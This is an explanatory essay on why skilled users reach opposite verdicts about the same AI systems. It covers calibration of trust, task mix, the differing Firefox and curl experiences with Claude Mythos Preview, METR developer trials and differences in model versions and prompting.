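# Why expert users reach opposite verdicts on the same AI systems, and how that distorts oversight

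## What trust, reliance and a polarized verdict mean

Skilled people who use the same AI systems often disagree about how good those systems are. One programmer hands a week's work to an AI agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps on its own, and is delighted with the result. A colleague with the same training tries the agent, spends the afternoon repairing its code and goes back to programming by hand. Each forms a verdict, an overall judgement of how capable and reliable the system is. These verdicts matter because companies and governments depend on such people to check AI output, rate and test new models, report failures and advise on risk.

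In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, published a widely quoted post on X about "a growing gap in understanding of AI capability". Karpathy wrote that some people had tried the free version of ChatGPT the year before, laughed at its mistakes and kept that opinion, while others paid for the newest agents and used them for programming, mathematics or research, where progress had been fastest. Karpathy thought both groups were describing something real. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, quoted the central passage, in which Karpathy contrasted OpenAI's voice mode, which would "fumble the dumbest questions", with its best coding agent, which could spend an hour restructuring an entire code base. Willison added that the voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model, which is not obvious to many people.

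Karpathy's own verdict had changed in the meantime. In October 2025, he thought agents were a promising idea but their execution was far from reliable (Fortune, 2025). By the following March, he said he had not written a line of code in months (Ma, 2026). The two statements don't strictly contradict, because the systems had changed and his earlier remark covered digital workers of every kind, not only programmers. Still, anyone who quoted the October verdict as his view in March would have misreported him.

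Axios' *The three realities of AI* divides people into three camps. Power users run agents around the clock. Doubters still think of AI as glitchy chatbots and viral failures. Resisters understand the technology, believe they know where it is going and want no part of it. Neither Karpathy nor Axios counted the people in each group, and many of the people Karpathy had in mind were casual users. This leaves the harder case of expert users who disagree with each other.

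### Trust, reliance and calibration

The vocabulary for such cases comes from research on autopilots, ship navigation and factory controls. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as the attitude that "an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of accepting a system's output, delegating to it or acting on what it produced. Either can occur without the other. An operator may trust an automatic controller but work by hand because there is no time to engage it, and a lawyer may distrust an AI summary but use it because the filing is due in an hour.

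Calibration is the match between a user's trust and the system's actual reliability on the task at hand. A user who expects nine correct answers in ten from a tool that gets six right is poorly calibrated. Lee and See describe trust as having high functional specificity when it attaches to particular functions of a machine, and low specificity when the user has a single opinion of the whole machine. This matters for AI because a user with one opinion of "the AI" will be badly calibrated on some tasks, even if that opinion is sensible on average.

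Parasuraman and Riley (1997) use "misuse" for over-reliance on automation and "disuse" for its neglect or underuse. The standard example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. An example of disuse comes from some paper mills, where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley attribute much disuse to false alarms, because people learn to ignore a device that gives them, even though it is sometimes right.

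Over-reliance is accepting output that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting, or never using, output that is right. The same person can do both in one day. These terms are less likely to be misread than "misuse", which in current writing on AI policy usually means deliberate harm, such as fraud or hacking.

### Two kinds of expertise

An "expert user" can be someone who knows the field in which the AI is used (domain expertise) or someone with long practice using the AI system itself (tool experience). In older studies of automation, experts tended to have both. Lee and See cite a finding that pilots, who are accustomed to automation, trusted it and relied on it more than students did. But pilots learn to fly and to use the autopilot in the same cockpit, so the comparison cannot show which kind of expertise made the difference. AI users can easily have one without the other. For example,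 a surgeon with thirty years' experience may have used the AI tool for only a month.

Among programmers, experience seems to go with less trust in AI and frequent use with more. Experienced developers typically show the highest rate of distrust, according to Stack Overflow (2026), a question-and-answer site for programmers that surveys its users every year. The Decoder reported that in the 2025 survey 20% of veteran developers "highly" distrusted AI and only about 3% trusted it strongly. In the same survey, 49% of people who used AI daily trusted it, against 30% of those who used it weekly. Daily users were also more favorable in 2026, on a question about attitude rather than trust. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 71% of them were at least somewhat positive about AI, against 62% of all respondents.

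These figures do not establish that practice with the tool creates trust. People who trust a tool use it more, and people it has let down stop using it, so the same figures would appear even if practice changed nobody's mind. The figures are also separate tallies, so they do not give the opinion of veterans who use AI every day, the most interesting group in the sample.

### Uneven capability

Calibrating trust in an AI system is hard because a system that is good at one task may be bad at a similar one. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, describes models that are excellent on one prompt and confidently wrong on another that differs only slightly in wording or context, while users can't see where the weak places are. Karpathy has called this "jagged intelligence". In *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026), three people averaged 96.1% on simple visual tasks such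 as counting tangled loops, while GPT-5.5 scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5, a model with strong results in reasoning and coding, scored 3.5%. Newer models may do better on those tasks. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) calls the unevenness "easy to observe and hard to explain", because researchers rarely know which intermediate steps a task requires of a large system, or whether the system carries them out.

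Gans compares a model's knowledge to the pylons of a bridge and its guesses to the planks between them, which are less reliable over longer spans. Suppose the bridge alternates between spans of 2 metres and spans of 8. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. In the full model, the pylons are placed at random with density λ. The average gap is then 1/λ, but the gap that contains a randomly chosen task averages 2/λ. Doubling λ halves both figures but leaves their ratio unchanged, which is why a much better model can still surprise people. A user who can tell where the model is reliable can use it only for those tasks, and so benefit from a model that wouldn't be worth using for someone who can't tell.

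The walker who crosses the whole bridge in Gans's example represents a user who tries an AI system on its full range of tasks. Working experts mostly use it only for their own kind of work, so two of them can reach opposite verdicts on the same system even if both judged it correctly on the tasks they gave it.

### What people are disagreeing about

People arguing about AI conflate disputes over what a system did, how far that result generalizes, and whether the technology is good or dangerous.

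A dispute over what the system did should end once both sides look at the same record. This would close much of the gap Karpathy described, since one side had watched a voice assistant and the other a coding agent. A shared record helps less when people measure different things. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked how much more value they created with AI, as distinct from how much faster they worked. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand. The researcher built it much faster but may have gained little value, because without AI they would never have bothered with a dashboard. Two colleagues who saw this could honestly report different benefits if one measured speed and the other measured value.

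How far a result generalizes is harder to settle, because records of past performance don't show it. People can agree that a model passed every coding test and still disagree about whether it could run a shop. Wiblin, reviewing the evidence from 2026, ranks the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI). The best attempts to measure this gap are still rather odd experiments, including a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

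The resisters in Axios' scheme may accept everything the power users say about capability and object for that very reason, so their opposition doesn't imply a low opinion of what AI can do. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found a similar pattern in a survey of 111 people with training or professional experience in machine learning. The safety researchers agreed more strongly than the academics that existing methods can produce AGI (an average of 3.57 against 2.40 on a five-point scale) and much less strongly that catastrophic risks are overstated (1.57 against 3.27). There were only about ten safety researchers, so the exact numbers mean little, but they are enough to show why it is unsafe to infer a low opinion of the technology from a person's alarm, or a high one from their enthusiasm.

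### Polarized, or only spread out

Opinions are polarized when they gather at two distant positions with few people in between. Opinions can also be widely spread without being polarized, and the usual summary statistics cannot distinguish the two cases. Suppose two groups of a hundred experts rate a system from 1 to 5. In the first group, twenty people choose each score. In the second, the counts from 1 up to 5 are 17, 32, 2, 32 and 17. Both groups have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of about 1.4, but only the second is polarized. Testing for polarization therefore requires checking whether the whole distribution has two peaks.

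Field's survey comes closest to claiming that experts form two camps. It reports that they "cluster into two viewpoints", one of AI as a controllable tool and one of AI as an uncontrollable agent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) later described these as "two polarized camps", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Field's clusters are sets of beliefs that correlate: people who think AIs will remain tools also tend to think that we can always switch them off. Beliefs can correlate without dividing people into two separate groups, just as height and weight do. Field also found plenty of common ground, with more than three-quarters of respondents agreeing that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only about 10% of those invited took part. The questions were about future AGI, so even answers that fell into two distinct groups would not have shown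 a split over any system now in use.

A better test is Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), which gives the full spread of answers from more than 14,000 people. On attitude to AI tools at work, 32% were very favourable, 30% somewhat favourable, 15% neutral, 15% somewhat unfavourable and 7% very unfavourable. The numbers fall at every step from the favourable end, and there is no second peak. On trust, the largest group by far, 48%, trusted AI output when they could easily verify it. Only 7% trusted it for many tasks including important decisions, and 12% did not trust it for most work. The same developers also judged task by task: about 75% rated AI useful for implementation and 35% for communication, figures that Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026) draws from the survey. (Some of the 35% reflects abstention, since 46% neither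 used AI for communication nor planned to.)

The same survey found a sharper split in 2025, when 46% of respondents distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trusted it, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). Opinion may well have softened since, but the 2026 question also offered conditional answers, and about four in five respondents chose one. Many people who would split on a plain question about trust agree once they can say they trust AI "when I can check it". The survey is also a limited test of expert opinion. Its respondents are not a random sample, as Our World in Data cautions, and they were judging AI tools in general, so the total could easily hide a split over one product.

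Behaviour looks slightly more divided. Jellyfish Research's *Luddites versus Lovers* measured the share of workdays on which thousands of engineers at more than a hundred companies used an AI coding tool. It calls the distribution "weakly bimodal", with a clear peak at 1–10% of days, a minor one at 61–70%, and about 40% of users in a broad middle band. Jellyfish concludes that there is a middle ground. But its polarization index divides the share of users at the two extremes by the share in the middle, and 60 over 40 gives 1.5, the threshold above which Jellyfish calls polarization strong. That figure doesn't quite fit the rest of the data, since no single tool scores above 1.28. In any case, these data measure reliance, and an engineer may avoid a tool for reasons unrelated to their opinion of it.

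There is good evidence that experts reach opposite verdicts, but not that they form two camps. None of these surveys shows two clear peaks of opinion, and none asked experts for a verdict on one named system. The case for polarized verdicts rests mostly on public argument, which draws in people with strong views. They are also few. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* calls the people fluent enough to compare two leading models on a coding benchmark "a tiny slice of the country".

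Opposite verdicts can harm oversight even when users haven't split into opposing camps. The process starts when users give a system different tasks, get different performance from it, see its successes and failures in a different order, and misjudge what they saw. The opinions they form then affect what they catch as reviewers, what they reward as raters, which failures they report, and what they tell policymakers. Most studies test only one of these steps, so the full sequence is an inference.

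## Different tasks give different verdicts

How far apart two accurate verdicts on the same AI system can be is a matter of simple arithmetic. Sort a user's tasks into types, multiply each type's share of the user's work by the system's success rate on that type, and add up the results:

observed success = Σ (share of use × success rate)

Suppose a system succeeds on 95% of type A tasks and 30% of type B tasks. A user whose work is 90% type A and 10% type B sees it succeed 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 30% = 88.5% of the time. For a user with the opposite mix, the figure is 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 30% = 36.5%. Both have counted correctly, but the first will probably call the system reliable and the second a waste of time.

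The 52-point gap is the 80-point difference between the users' task mixes multiplied by the 65-point difference between the system's success rates. It is large only when the users do different work and the system is much better at some tasks than others. More practice doesn't close it. After a thousand tasks each, the first user has seen about 885 successes and the second about 365, and both have more reason to be confident in their verdicts than before.

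These users will also disagree about progress. If a new version doubles the success rate on type B to 60%, the second user's observed success rate rises by 27 points and the first user's by only 3, so the first user hardly notices what the second sees as a breakthrough.

Even the same success rate can justify different decisions. In Gans's model, how much error a user can tolerate depends on the stakes and on how easily the user can check the answer. A programmer who can test a suggestion in a minute may welcome a tool that works 36.5% of the time, while a pharmacist may rightly refuse one that works 88.5% of the time.

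This assumes that the system would do equally well for either user on the same task. In practice, the user's skill and the product version also change the success rates, but different tasks alone are enough to produce opposite verdicts.

### Firefox and curl

In the spring of 2026, experienced software engineers published nearly opposite verdicts on one AI model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model in April, claiming it was much better than earlier models at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use). The company withheld it from the public and first offered it to selected organizations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software.

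On 21 April, Mozilla announced in *The zero-days are numbered* that version 150 of its Firefox web browser fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had identified. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148. Mozilla's engineers had spent years studying the work of the world's best security researchers, and they judged Mythos Preview "every bit as capable". They added that an elite human researcher could have found every bug they had seen.

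Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), published in May, rates 180 of the 271 bugs high in severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs across all its April releases, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month in 2025. Mythos Preview doesn't account for all of them. Besides the 271, outsiders reported 41 and Mozilla found 111 itself, roughly a third with Mythos Preview, a third with other AI models and a third with older techniques.

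The verdict on curl was very different. curl is a small program for moving data across the internet, with a code library that other software uses. Its developers estimate that it has more than 20 billion installations, including in phones, cars, televisions and game consoles. Daniel Stenberg, its founder and lead developer, accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview, but after waiting weeks for it he agreed to let someone else run the scan and send him the results. He described them in May in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, which begins "yes, as in singular one".

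The scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After some hours of review, curl's security team agreed with one, which it rated low in severity. Three were false positives describing shortcomings already covered in curl's documentation, and the last was an ordinary bug. The scan also reported about twenty other bugs, with good explanations and hardly any false alarms. Stenberg concluded that "the big hype around this model so far was primarily marketing", because he saw no evidence that the model found more problems, or more advanced ones, than earlier AI tools had.

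Stenberg wrote in the same post that AI tools are significantly better at finding security flaws than any traditional code analyser, and that projects which don't use them leave flaws for attackers to find. His complaint was that Mythos Preview improved little on its predecessors. He also pointed out that curl was only one code base and that the model might do much better elsewhere.

The two headline numbers, 271 and 1, aren't counts of quite the same thing. Mozilla generally rates a bug as high-severity based on how the program crashes, without building a working attack. It assumes that someone could exploit any such bug with enough effort, but also says that one is usually not enough to compromise the browser, which has several layers of defence. Rating bugs this way is sensible for a browser, which has to run code from any website the user visits, but it produces higher counts than requiring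 proof of harm would. Firefox is also far larger than curl, which has 176,000 lines of code, so it can contain more bugs.

### Reconciling the two verdicts

In June, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It distinguished finding a flaw from developing an exploit, which is a working way to take advantage of the flaw. The evidence on exploits was strong. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index, which put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Stenberg's post covered only the search for flaws, so it had little bearing on Anthropic's claim about exploits.

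Some critics had argued that GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview. They weren't necessarily wrong, because some of the published test results were for an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a copy saved partway through its development, and that checkpoint was close to GPT-5.5. Members of Project Glasswing received a stronger version in April.

Other comparisons used the April version but relied on nearly saturated benchmarks, where both models scored close to the maximum. Faulty questions can put that maximum well below 100%. If they cap scores at 90%, two models that score 88% and 89% may differ greatly in ability, and only a harder test can show whether they do. Newer benchmarks of exploit development revealed a large gap between the two models.

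The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organizations, and the totals exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Project Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, and that much extra searching would turn up more flaws even with an older model. Reports from companies in the programme have the same ambiguity. Palo Alto Networks, a security firm, said AI had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, but was describing several leading models, including OpenAI's. Mozilla credited both better models and its own improved software for directing them, and it had already found serious bugs with models that anyone could buy.

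The projects also differed in how much AI tools had already searched their code. Before Mythos Preview, other AI tools had prompted between two and three hundred bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months, including probably a dozen or more confirmed vulnerabilities. Mozilla had tried older models too, but they raised too many false alarms to be practical, and its productive AI searches began only in February. In terms of the formula, Mythos Preview had plenty of type A tasks in Firefox, flaws within its reach that nobody had yet removed, but mostly type B tasks in curl.

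Epoch AI suggested that earlier tools had already found everything in curl that Mythos Preview could have found. That may be true, but curl still had vulnerabilities. Stenberg warned against assuming otherwise in his post *The pressure* (2026), when twelve confirmed vulnerabilities were awaiting publication. The late June release fixed 18, a record, according to his *Daniel's week* email of June 26, 2026. Six of them came from AISLE, a security company with its own AI system, and one of the 18 had been in the code since 2001. The May scan had therefore missed flaws that other people and tools found within weeks.

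However, curl was also a hard target for OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. A security engineer from Trail of Bits spent a dedicated week on it, working with OpenAI and presumably using its models. That week produced 22 issues, of which curl's team had confirmed one as a vulnerability when Stenberg emailed on June 12, 2026.

Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly better at exploiting flaws, and that its advantage in finding them was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better. This seems right, and it means both original verdicts were partly correct. Mozilla had good reason to be impressed, but its numbers don't show how much of the result came from the new model and how much from the money, staff and software around it. Stenberg had good reason to see little improvement on curl, but "primarily marketing" was too strong, because half of the claim concerned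 an ability he hadn't tested. Settling the rest would require running Mythos Preview and an older model on the same code with the same software and budget, and none of these accounts describes such a test.

### What later scans of curl found

The argument continued after June, and curl remained the main test case. On 24 August Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find no more problems in curl and that OpenAI's security tool showed an empty list. AISLE then ran its own system and sent 29 reports, and within days curl's team had accepted six of them as low-severity vulnerabilities. This account comes from *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026). (A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.) Stanislav Fort works for AISLE, which sells the system that found the six, but curl's maintainers decided which findings were real. The six-to-zero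 result comes from one comparison on one code base, with no figures for how much computing each side used. It is still good evidence that a leading AI tool can show an empty list when there are vulnerabilities left to find.

By October, Anthropic had too few people to check what its models produced. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that the models had found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software in six months, and that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of them. The new service gets findings to enrolled projects faster by sending them straight from the models, with no human review first, as Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page explains.

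curl enrolled, and in early November it received a message disclosing 45 vulnerabilities. Its maintainers agreed that five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs at all, and one was exactly backwards: the suggested repair would have introduced the very flaw that it warned about. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, judged the reports to be of high quality but "way too eager" to call things vulnerabilities.

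The same 45 findings give two very different success rates. Five were confirmed as vulnerabilities, or 11%, which is below the average for the reports curl received in 2026. But 41 of the 45, or 91%, pointed to a real problem of some kind. A maintainer who has to decide quickly what is dangerous will care about the 11%, while one who wants better code will care about the 91%. The 11% can't be compared directly with the one in five from May, because curl had recently begun to dismiss far-fetched problems that it might once have rated low.

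Stenberg doubted that the service was worth the effort if its findings stayed so trivial, but he accepted that AI was finding real flaws. In his October post *"ignore the slop"*, he wrote that invented AI reports had practically disappeared since the spring and that the harder problem was now the large volume of good ones. By mid-November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. Someone who knows only that he called Mythos marketing would badly misjudge his opinion of AI security tools.

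### Tasks missing from the count

The choice of tasks can also distort a formal experiment. METR's early-2025 trial found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down. METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it the following February, with data from 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks that the developers had chosen from their own projects. For each task, a random draw decided whether the developer could use AI, and the developer recorded how long the work took. The draw should make the two groups of tasks alike on average, so that any difference in time comes from the AI.

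Returning developers took 18% less time on tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone rules out the possibility that AI made no difference.

METR called its data "only very weak evidence" about how much the speed-up had grown, mainly because developers had kept some tasks out of the trial. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty hours by hand. Other developers declined to take part, and METR's cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably made refusing easier. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

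Random assignment can't correct for the tasks that developers withhold, because it balances only the ones they submit. Suppose a developer's tasks all take equally long by hand, and AI saves 5% of the time on two-thirds of them and 50% on the rest, for an average saving of 20%. If the developer withholds the third with the larger saving, the trial will measure a saving of 5%, which is correct for the submitted tasks but not for all of the developer's work.

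METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound for these developers. It also thinks the problem affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error, and it warns that developers' own reports of very large gains can be unreliable. So we can't tell from the trial how right the enthusiasts are, but it does show that trials like this tend to miss them and the tasks that made them enthusiastic.

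*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* looked for the same pattern among the tasks that developers did submit. The estimated speed-up was 12% on tasks where they had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on other tasks. Adjusting for the missing tasks and developers raised the overall estimate from about 6% to 20%. The author chose values for this adjustment that leaned towards high speed-ups, to see how much selection could matter, so the 20% is not a best guess.

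Outside an experiment, people can choose tasks that suit the tool. Some of METR's developers said they now attempted different kinds of work to make use of what AI does well. Their mix of tasks had moved towards type A, so a colleague who kept the old mix would see less benefit from the same tool.

### From the tasks people see to the ones they don't

Users watch a system do some tasks and guess how it would do on others. Both sides of the Mythos dispute did this. Mozilla used its experience with Firefox to predict a world in which defenders could find every defect. Stenberg drew a conclusion about the hype as a whole from one scan of curl, though he added that he could only comment on curl.

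*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls this kind of inference the human generalization function. The function describes what a person believes about a system's chances on one question after seeing how the system answered another. The paper uses the same sum as the task-mix formula, except that the shares aren't fixed, because people give a system the tasks they expect it to do well. If h(x | f) is question x's share of the questions people give to model f, and t(x) is 1 when the model's answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, then observed success is Σ h(x | f) × t(x). This figure can rise if the model answers more questions correctly, or fall if people give it more questions that it can't answer.

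A better model can therefore have a lower success rate in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second will do at least as well as the first on any fixed test. A user who realizes the first model's limits will ask it only arithmetic questions and see a 100% success rate. The same user may infer from the second model's success at multivariable calculus that it can do any mathematics. If they then divide their questions equally among the three subjects, their success rate will be 67%.

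To find out how people generalize, Vafa and colleagues surveyed paid online participants. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. This gave 18,972 judgements about questions on 79 subjects, ranging from law and literature to logic puzzles. For most pairs of questions picked at random, people didn't change their estimate. The changes they did make followed a pattern that a small language model could learn from the survey. Given a pair of questions that changed someone's mind and a pair that didn't, the model ranked the two correctly 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a simple rule based only on whether the answer they had seen was right.

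Errors changed people's beliefs more often than successes did. The trained model's estimates of the chance that a belief would change averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Difficulty seemed to matter too. A right answer to an easy question barely changed people's confidence in the system on a hard one, but a wrong answer was more likely to shift it. This is a reasonable way to judge a person, since someone who fails at arithmetic is unlikely to be good at calculus, but it works badly for a system that can fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at ones they find hard. Llama-2 70B, one of the models in the study, correctly tracked the players' positions in a puzzle about a football team but failed a very similar puzzle that people had expected it to solve.

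Vafa and colleagues also examined how such guesses affect results when mistakes do more harm. If a wrong answer does α times as much harm as a right answer does good, a person should use the model only when they think the chance of a right answer is at least α/(1 + α). That is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. The researchers scored eight models on how well people's expectations matched the models' actual answers. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, scored highest at the 50% threshold (0.569) but lowest at the 99% threshold (0.379) because people had become too confident in it.

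That reversal is smaller than it sounds. The best score at the 99% threshold was 0.392, from a much smaller model, so all eight models scored close together. The expectations also came from the small language model trained on the survey, which stood in for people. The result supports the claim that capability doesn't guarantee good calibration more strongly than the claim that stronger models are more dangerous to rely on.

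Other experiments have found people making similar mistakes. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) found that people project human ideas of difficulty onto language models, according to the summary in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025). The models in the 2024 survey by Vafa and colleagues are now very old, and they expected that people's guesses might change as they got to know the technology better. Their survey also pooled everyone's answers and didn't single out experts, so it doesn't show whether two experts who see the same results would draw different conclusions from them, which would be a second reason for opposite verdicts.

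It would also change what they see next. Suppose two users with the 10/90 mix have both seen 36.5% success. One concludes that the system is bad at type B, stops using it for those tasks, and from then on sees it succeed 95% of the time, although the system has not changed. The other concludes that it is bad at everything, stops using it, and never finds out how well it does type A.

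## Skill, product version and effort change what the user sees

An AI system may work much better for one person than for another, even on the same task. Two engineers fixing the same bug may be using different models under the same product name. One may let the agent run the project's tests, while the other pastes in a single file and describes the rest from memory. One may try once and the other ten times. The prompting, tools, computing budget and effort that someone uses to draw performance from a model are together called elicitation. Few users record theirs, so two people comparing verdicts often can't tell whether they used the system in the same way.

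### One name, several models

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that free users would get GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in the family, by default, while Plus and Pro subscribers had GPT-5.6 Sol and a new slider for how much thought went into each answer. Free users also got a "Think" button, but it only made Luna reason for longer. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* called the difference in quality hard to miss and suggested that many people were unaware of it because they assume "ChatGPT is ChatGPT". OpenAI objected, correctly, that Luna was better than the model free users had before, but a free user and a subscriber arguing about how good ChatGPT is may still be judging different models.

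In OpenAI's internal test on questions about finance, medicine and law, the share of answers with a factual error was about 62% lower for Luna and 68% lower for Sol than for an older model. Luna's users would therefore see roughly a fifth more faulty answers than Sol's (38% of the old error rate, compared with 32%). A difference that small is unlikely to produce opposite verdicts by itself. The gap may be wider on harder work. The Decoder described a case in which an earlier small model got a data analysis completely wrong and its larger counterpart did not.

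These details soon went out of date. Ubergizmo's *ChatGPT Adds GPT-6 For Everyone, Featuring Dynamic Maps And Diagrams* (2026) reports that OpenAI began giving GPT-6 to all ChatGPT users in October. According to OpenAI's help pages, which models and thinking levels a user can choose still depends on their plan and workspace settings, so an employer may decide which version an expert sees at work. Many users don't check which version they're using, and Gizmodo thought OpenAI was almost certainly counting on that when it earlier switched free users to its cheapest model.

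Subscribers who can choose a model don't all choose the same one. In February 2026, people with paid Claude accounts used Opus, Anthropic's strongest class of model at the time, for 55% of their computing and mathematical tasks, and weaker models for the rest. Two programmers who both say they use Claude could therefore be describing different systems.

### Tests, context and repeated attempts

Results also depend on what the user gives the system to work with. In March 2026 Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, used a coding agent to speed up Liquid, the company's open-source software for filling in web page templates. He gave the agent written instructions and a script that ran Liquid's tests and measured its speed. The agent ran about 120 experiments and produced a version that was 53% faster on the benchmarks, although hundreds of people had been refining the code for 20 years.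 Willison argues that this would have been impossible without Liquid's 974 unit tests, small automatic checks that show at once when a change has broken something.

The value of such tests is easy to calculate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An agent that has a 10% chance of success per attempt has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty. But the user benefits only if something can pick out the successful attempt. If the project has a good test suite, a script can do this overnight. Otherwise, somebody has to read all twenty attempts and may choose a wrong one. Two equally skilled engineers who type identical requests can therefore get very different results only because one works on a well-tested project.

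Background information makes a similar difference. Lütke prefers "context engineering" to "prompt engineering" because he sees the core skill as giving the model everything it needs for the task to be solvable. That can include examples, documents, tools and a record of earlier work. Users can't expect an agent to follow company accounting rules it has never been given, however well they word the request.

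The wording of prompts may be getting less important. In *How To Do Things With Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) compared 1,000 publicly shared ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The largest change was a shift of 14.9 percentage points from stating the requested action to leaving the system to infer it. They think users have learned that the system needs less explicit instructions. They analysed only the wording, so we don't know how often the less explicit prompts got users what they wanted.

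### How much of an upgrade depends on the user

An experiment has separated the effect of a better model from the effect of better prompts. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 online participants to reproduce a picture by describing it to an image generator. They randomly assigned each participant to DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with another model secretly rewriting the prompts. Each participant had at least ten attempts, and the best performers earned a bonus. Software scored how closely each image matched the target.

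The DALL-E 3 group did better, but its members had also adjusted their prompts to suit the stronger model. The researchers therefore ran the DALL-E 2 group's prompts through DALL-E 3 and split the total gain in two:

model effect = (new model, old prompts) − (old model, old prompts)

prompting effect = (new model, new prompts) − (new model, old prompts)

The model effect made up 51% of the gain and the prompting effect 49%, so a user who kept the old prompts would have seen only about half of it. The secret rewriting, which was meant to help, eliminated 58% of the gain.

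The journal version of *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* adds a second experiment, in which people designed a logo for an imaginary organization and had no target to match. Better prompts accounted for only about 7% of the gain in that experiment, and automatic rewriting helped slightly. The paper groups writing code for a specific problem with tasks that have a fixed target, so prompting may matter a lot in programming. However, both experiments used image generators that are now old.

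The paper also has a simple mathematical model of what should happen as AI improves. For a task with a clear best result, a user who puts in the ideal amount of effort reaches a quality of

1 − k/(θs)

where θ is the model's capacity, s is the user's skill and k is the cost of effort. Doubling θ halves everyone's distance from a perfect result. A skilled user who was at 90% rises to 95%, an unskilled one who was at 60% rises to 80%, and the gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 15. If this is right, differences in skill should produce smaller differences in verdict as models improve, at least on tasks with a ceiling.

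### Does practice help?

Anthropic (2026) compared newer and more experienced users in the March edition of its Economic Index, a regular report on how people use Claude. In data from one week in February, people who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. Part of that difference could reflect a different choice of tasks. It fell to about 3 points when Anthropic compared people within the same narrow type of task, and was about 4 points after further adjustments for the model, the kind of use and the country.

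Long-standing users were also more likely to refine Claude's work over several exchanges. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that they were 8.7 percentage points less likely to just give Claude an instruction and leave it to do the work. These differences fit the idea that people learn to use the system better, but the data can't confirm it.

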